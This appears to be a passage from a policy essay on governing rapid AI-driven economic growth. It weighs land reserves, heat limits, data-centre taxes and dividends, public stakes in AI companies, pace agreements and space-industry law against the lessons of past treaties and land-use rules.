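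A later government could cancel the reserve when the land becomes valuable. Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues found in 2019 that governments in 73 countries had shrunk, weakened or abolished protected areas more than 3,700 times since 1892, often to make way for industry. The reserve would be harder to cancel if only a referendum could abolish it, as with the Kansas ban, but it would still depend on voters having power.

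A land cap also wouldn't stop the planet from overheating. Nuclear plants as compact as Palo Verde could produce 1.9 PW of electricity on 5% of the land. They would release about 5.6 PW of heat, enough to warm the planet by more than 3°C before feedbacks.

Governments would therefore need a limit on heat as well. A limit of 0.5 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth, would allow 255 TW of added heat, nearly 13 times humanity's present energy use. That heat would cause about 0.4°C of warming, including feedbacks. An equal division would give each person 31 kW. Countries would have to agree on the shares, and a country that exceeded its share would keep all the extra power while the resulting warming affected the whole world.

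### Taxes and dividends

A government could tax machines and pay the money to everyone as a dividend. A worldwide tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres would raise $4.9 billion a year at their 2025 consumption, or 59 cents per person. At 6 PW it would raise about $64,000 per person a year, if electricity were still expensive enough for anyone to pay the tax. A tax set as a percentage of the price would adjust automatically as electricity got cheaper, but it would raise less.

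A tax on computing encourages companies to move their data centres abroad. Land can't be moved, so governments could instead tax its rent, excluding any buildings or panels on it. This tax would raise little while land was plentiful and much more once developers were bidding against each other for it. If all the world's land earned the $10,500 a hectare each year that a solar company could afford, an 80% tax would pay everyone about $15,000 a year. Landowners would fight the tax, and by then they would have much more money to do so.

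Texas subsidises data centres through a sales-tax exemption. The exemption is projected to cost $3.3 billion in the 2028–2029 budget period, up from $14.6 million in 2014–2015, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). The projected cost is about $50 a year for each resident. Abbott, who signed the exemption into law, now wants to end it, as do senators from both parties.

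Alaska shows how a dividend can shrink. In 1976, a year before oil began flowing through the trans-Alaska pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund. The fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the money in the fund, but ordinary law sets the dividend. When oil revenue fell, the governor halved the 2016 payment, and later payments have often been below the old formula.

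### Owning the machines

Public ownership would give people part of the profits without the government having to tax those profits each year. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies, or a government could require the companies to issue some to it. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares.

The stake needed depends on the aim. If a fund owns a share p of all capital and pays everyone equally, and income from the rest has a Gini coefficient G, then inequality overall is

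(1 − p) × G

Trammell and Patel's illustration gave a Gini coefficient of 0.95 when nearly all income came from capital. Lowering it to 0.42, about the level the World Bank reports for American incomes today, would take a fund that owned 56% of everything. Preventing poverty would take far less. In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, 1% of output would give everyone about $14,000 a year, today's world average.

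A national fund leaves out people in countries without one. A country with no AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones, but the country where those companies are based could freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. A fund also gives whoever controls it great power over people with no other income, and its shares would be worthless after an AI takeover.

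### Agreeing on a pace

Companies or countries could agree to develop AI more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company can carry out the other two steps alone. An agreement between rivals to restrict what they produce may also break competition law, so governments would probably have to authorise it.

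Pacing AI research wouldn't by itself limit how many data centres anyone built. If a separate cap held growth in their electricity use to 10% a year, going from 55 GW to 6 PW would take 122 years, compared with 24 in Binder's automated economy on solar power. But a cap on electricity wouldn't limit what AI could do, because AI systems keep getting more efficient. Inspectors would have to count chips as well, and find the ones that companies or armies had hidden.

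### Moving industry off the Earth

Bezos wants heavy industry to move into space so that people can keep the Earth for homes and light industry. This would require cheap launches, factories in space that could copy themselves, and a ban on covering the land in the meantime. Even then, the owners of the space industry could end up far more powerful than any government on Earth, leaving people dependent on their goodwill.

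The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, sets the basic rules. Under Article II, space, including the Moon and planets, is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means, so no country can annex the Moon by building on it. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them, as the US does through the FCC for SpaceX's satellites.

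The treaty doesn't specify whether a company may own what it digs up. The United States passed a law in 2015 allowing its citizens to own material they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. More than 50 countries, but not China or Russia, have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles which state that extraction isn't inherently appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would treat the Moon's resources as the common heritage of humanity, but none of the major space powers has joined it.

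The distinction between owning a tonne of lunar metal and owning the Moon is workable while mines are small, but it's hard to see what it would mean if a company took Mercury apart and owned each piece. The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how many satellites a country may license or how much sunlight they may block. Countries must show "due regard" for others' interests and consult them before activities that might cause harmful interference, but no court has automatic authority over a country that refuses to stop. Any member can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

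### Whether restraint means losing

The main objection to all these proposals is that a country or company that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. How true this is depends on what the country or company gives up. The table compares two countries that start out equal and whose economies grow at 0.48 a year if they reinvest everything. One of them pays out a share of its output to its people, which is assumed to reduce its growth by the same proportion.

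| What one country does | How much smaller its economy is after ten years |
|---|---|
| Reserves 30% of its land | No smaller, if it hasn't yet filled the other 70% |
| Pays out 1% of output | 5% |
| Pays out 10% of output | 38% |
| Pauses growth for one year | 38% |
| Pays out half of output | 91% |

A land reserve doesn't slow a country's growth until the rest of its land is full. At that growth rate, a rival without a reserve would then need only nine months to fill its last 30%. A country could also afford a small dividend, and its rival's government would probably have to pay its own people something too. The objection is strongest against a pause by one country alone, because that country would fall far behind almost immediately. A limit on pace therefore needs an agreement, unlike a land reserve.

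The American experience in 2026 also suggests that rivals don't always take advantage of restraint. Within three weeks of New York pausing permits, Governor Abbott ordered a pause in Texas because voters there had similar complaints. Goldman estimated that states likely to restrict data centres held about 45% of planned American capacity. These complaints might not spread so easily between countries, though, especially to those where residents can't vote a governor out.

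### How earlier rules held up

Land-use law has protected land fairly well where one government controls the territory and keeps enforcing the rules. Green belts, the protected land around English cities, cover about an eighth of England and have survived for decades, even though land with permission for housing can sell for a hundred times the price of farmland. One reason is that homeowners benefit from green belts and vote. Brazil cut deforestation in the Amazon by about 80% between 2004 and 2012, partly by using satellites to direct inspectors, but clearing increased again when later governments weakened enforcement.

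Arms control has a more mixed record. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from some 70,000 in the 1980s. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it.

Environmental treaties have worked best when staying outside them was expensive. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-damaging chemicals it controls. Members restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. Industry had substitutes, and members paid poorer countries to switch to them. When somebody began making a banned chemical again in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable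 penalty for outsiders. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

An agreement to limit computing could borrow from the Montreal Protocol. Satellites can detect very large data centres, and members could refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Refusing sales would work only while a few suppliers dominated the industry. Countries would also be much more tempted to cheat than under the Montreal Protocol, because other refrigerants could replace the banned ones but computing has no substitute.

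### What has to come before rapid growth

Legislatures and treaty conferences are slow compared with an economy that doubles every 17 months. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took 21 years to negotiate and bring into force. In that time, such an economy would grow about 24,000-fold.

New rules also often exempt projects that already have approval. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that state law protects many approved data centres from the November ballot measures, and that commentators expect these centres to become more valuable because they will face less new competition. If lawmakers took 17 months to pass such a limit, exempt capacity would double in that time.

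Land reserves and limits on heat need to be in place before the growth starts, while few companies have much to lose from them. Public stakes in AI companies also need to come early, because they will cost more once investors expect those companies to own most of the economy. So do agreements on pace, because the leading country would have less reason to sign after pulling far ahead. Tax rates can change later, but the constitutional right to collect a tax and share out the revenue is safer if voters secure it while governments still need them, as Alaskans did before the oil arrived.

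These limits can work only if regulators know who is using how much land, power and water. In Texas, the developers of 95% of the audited projects had answered the state's questions by 3 December. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, but KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that the developers of only six were willing.
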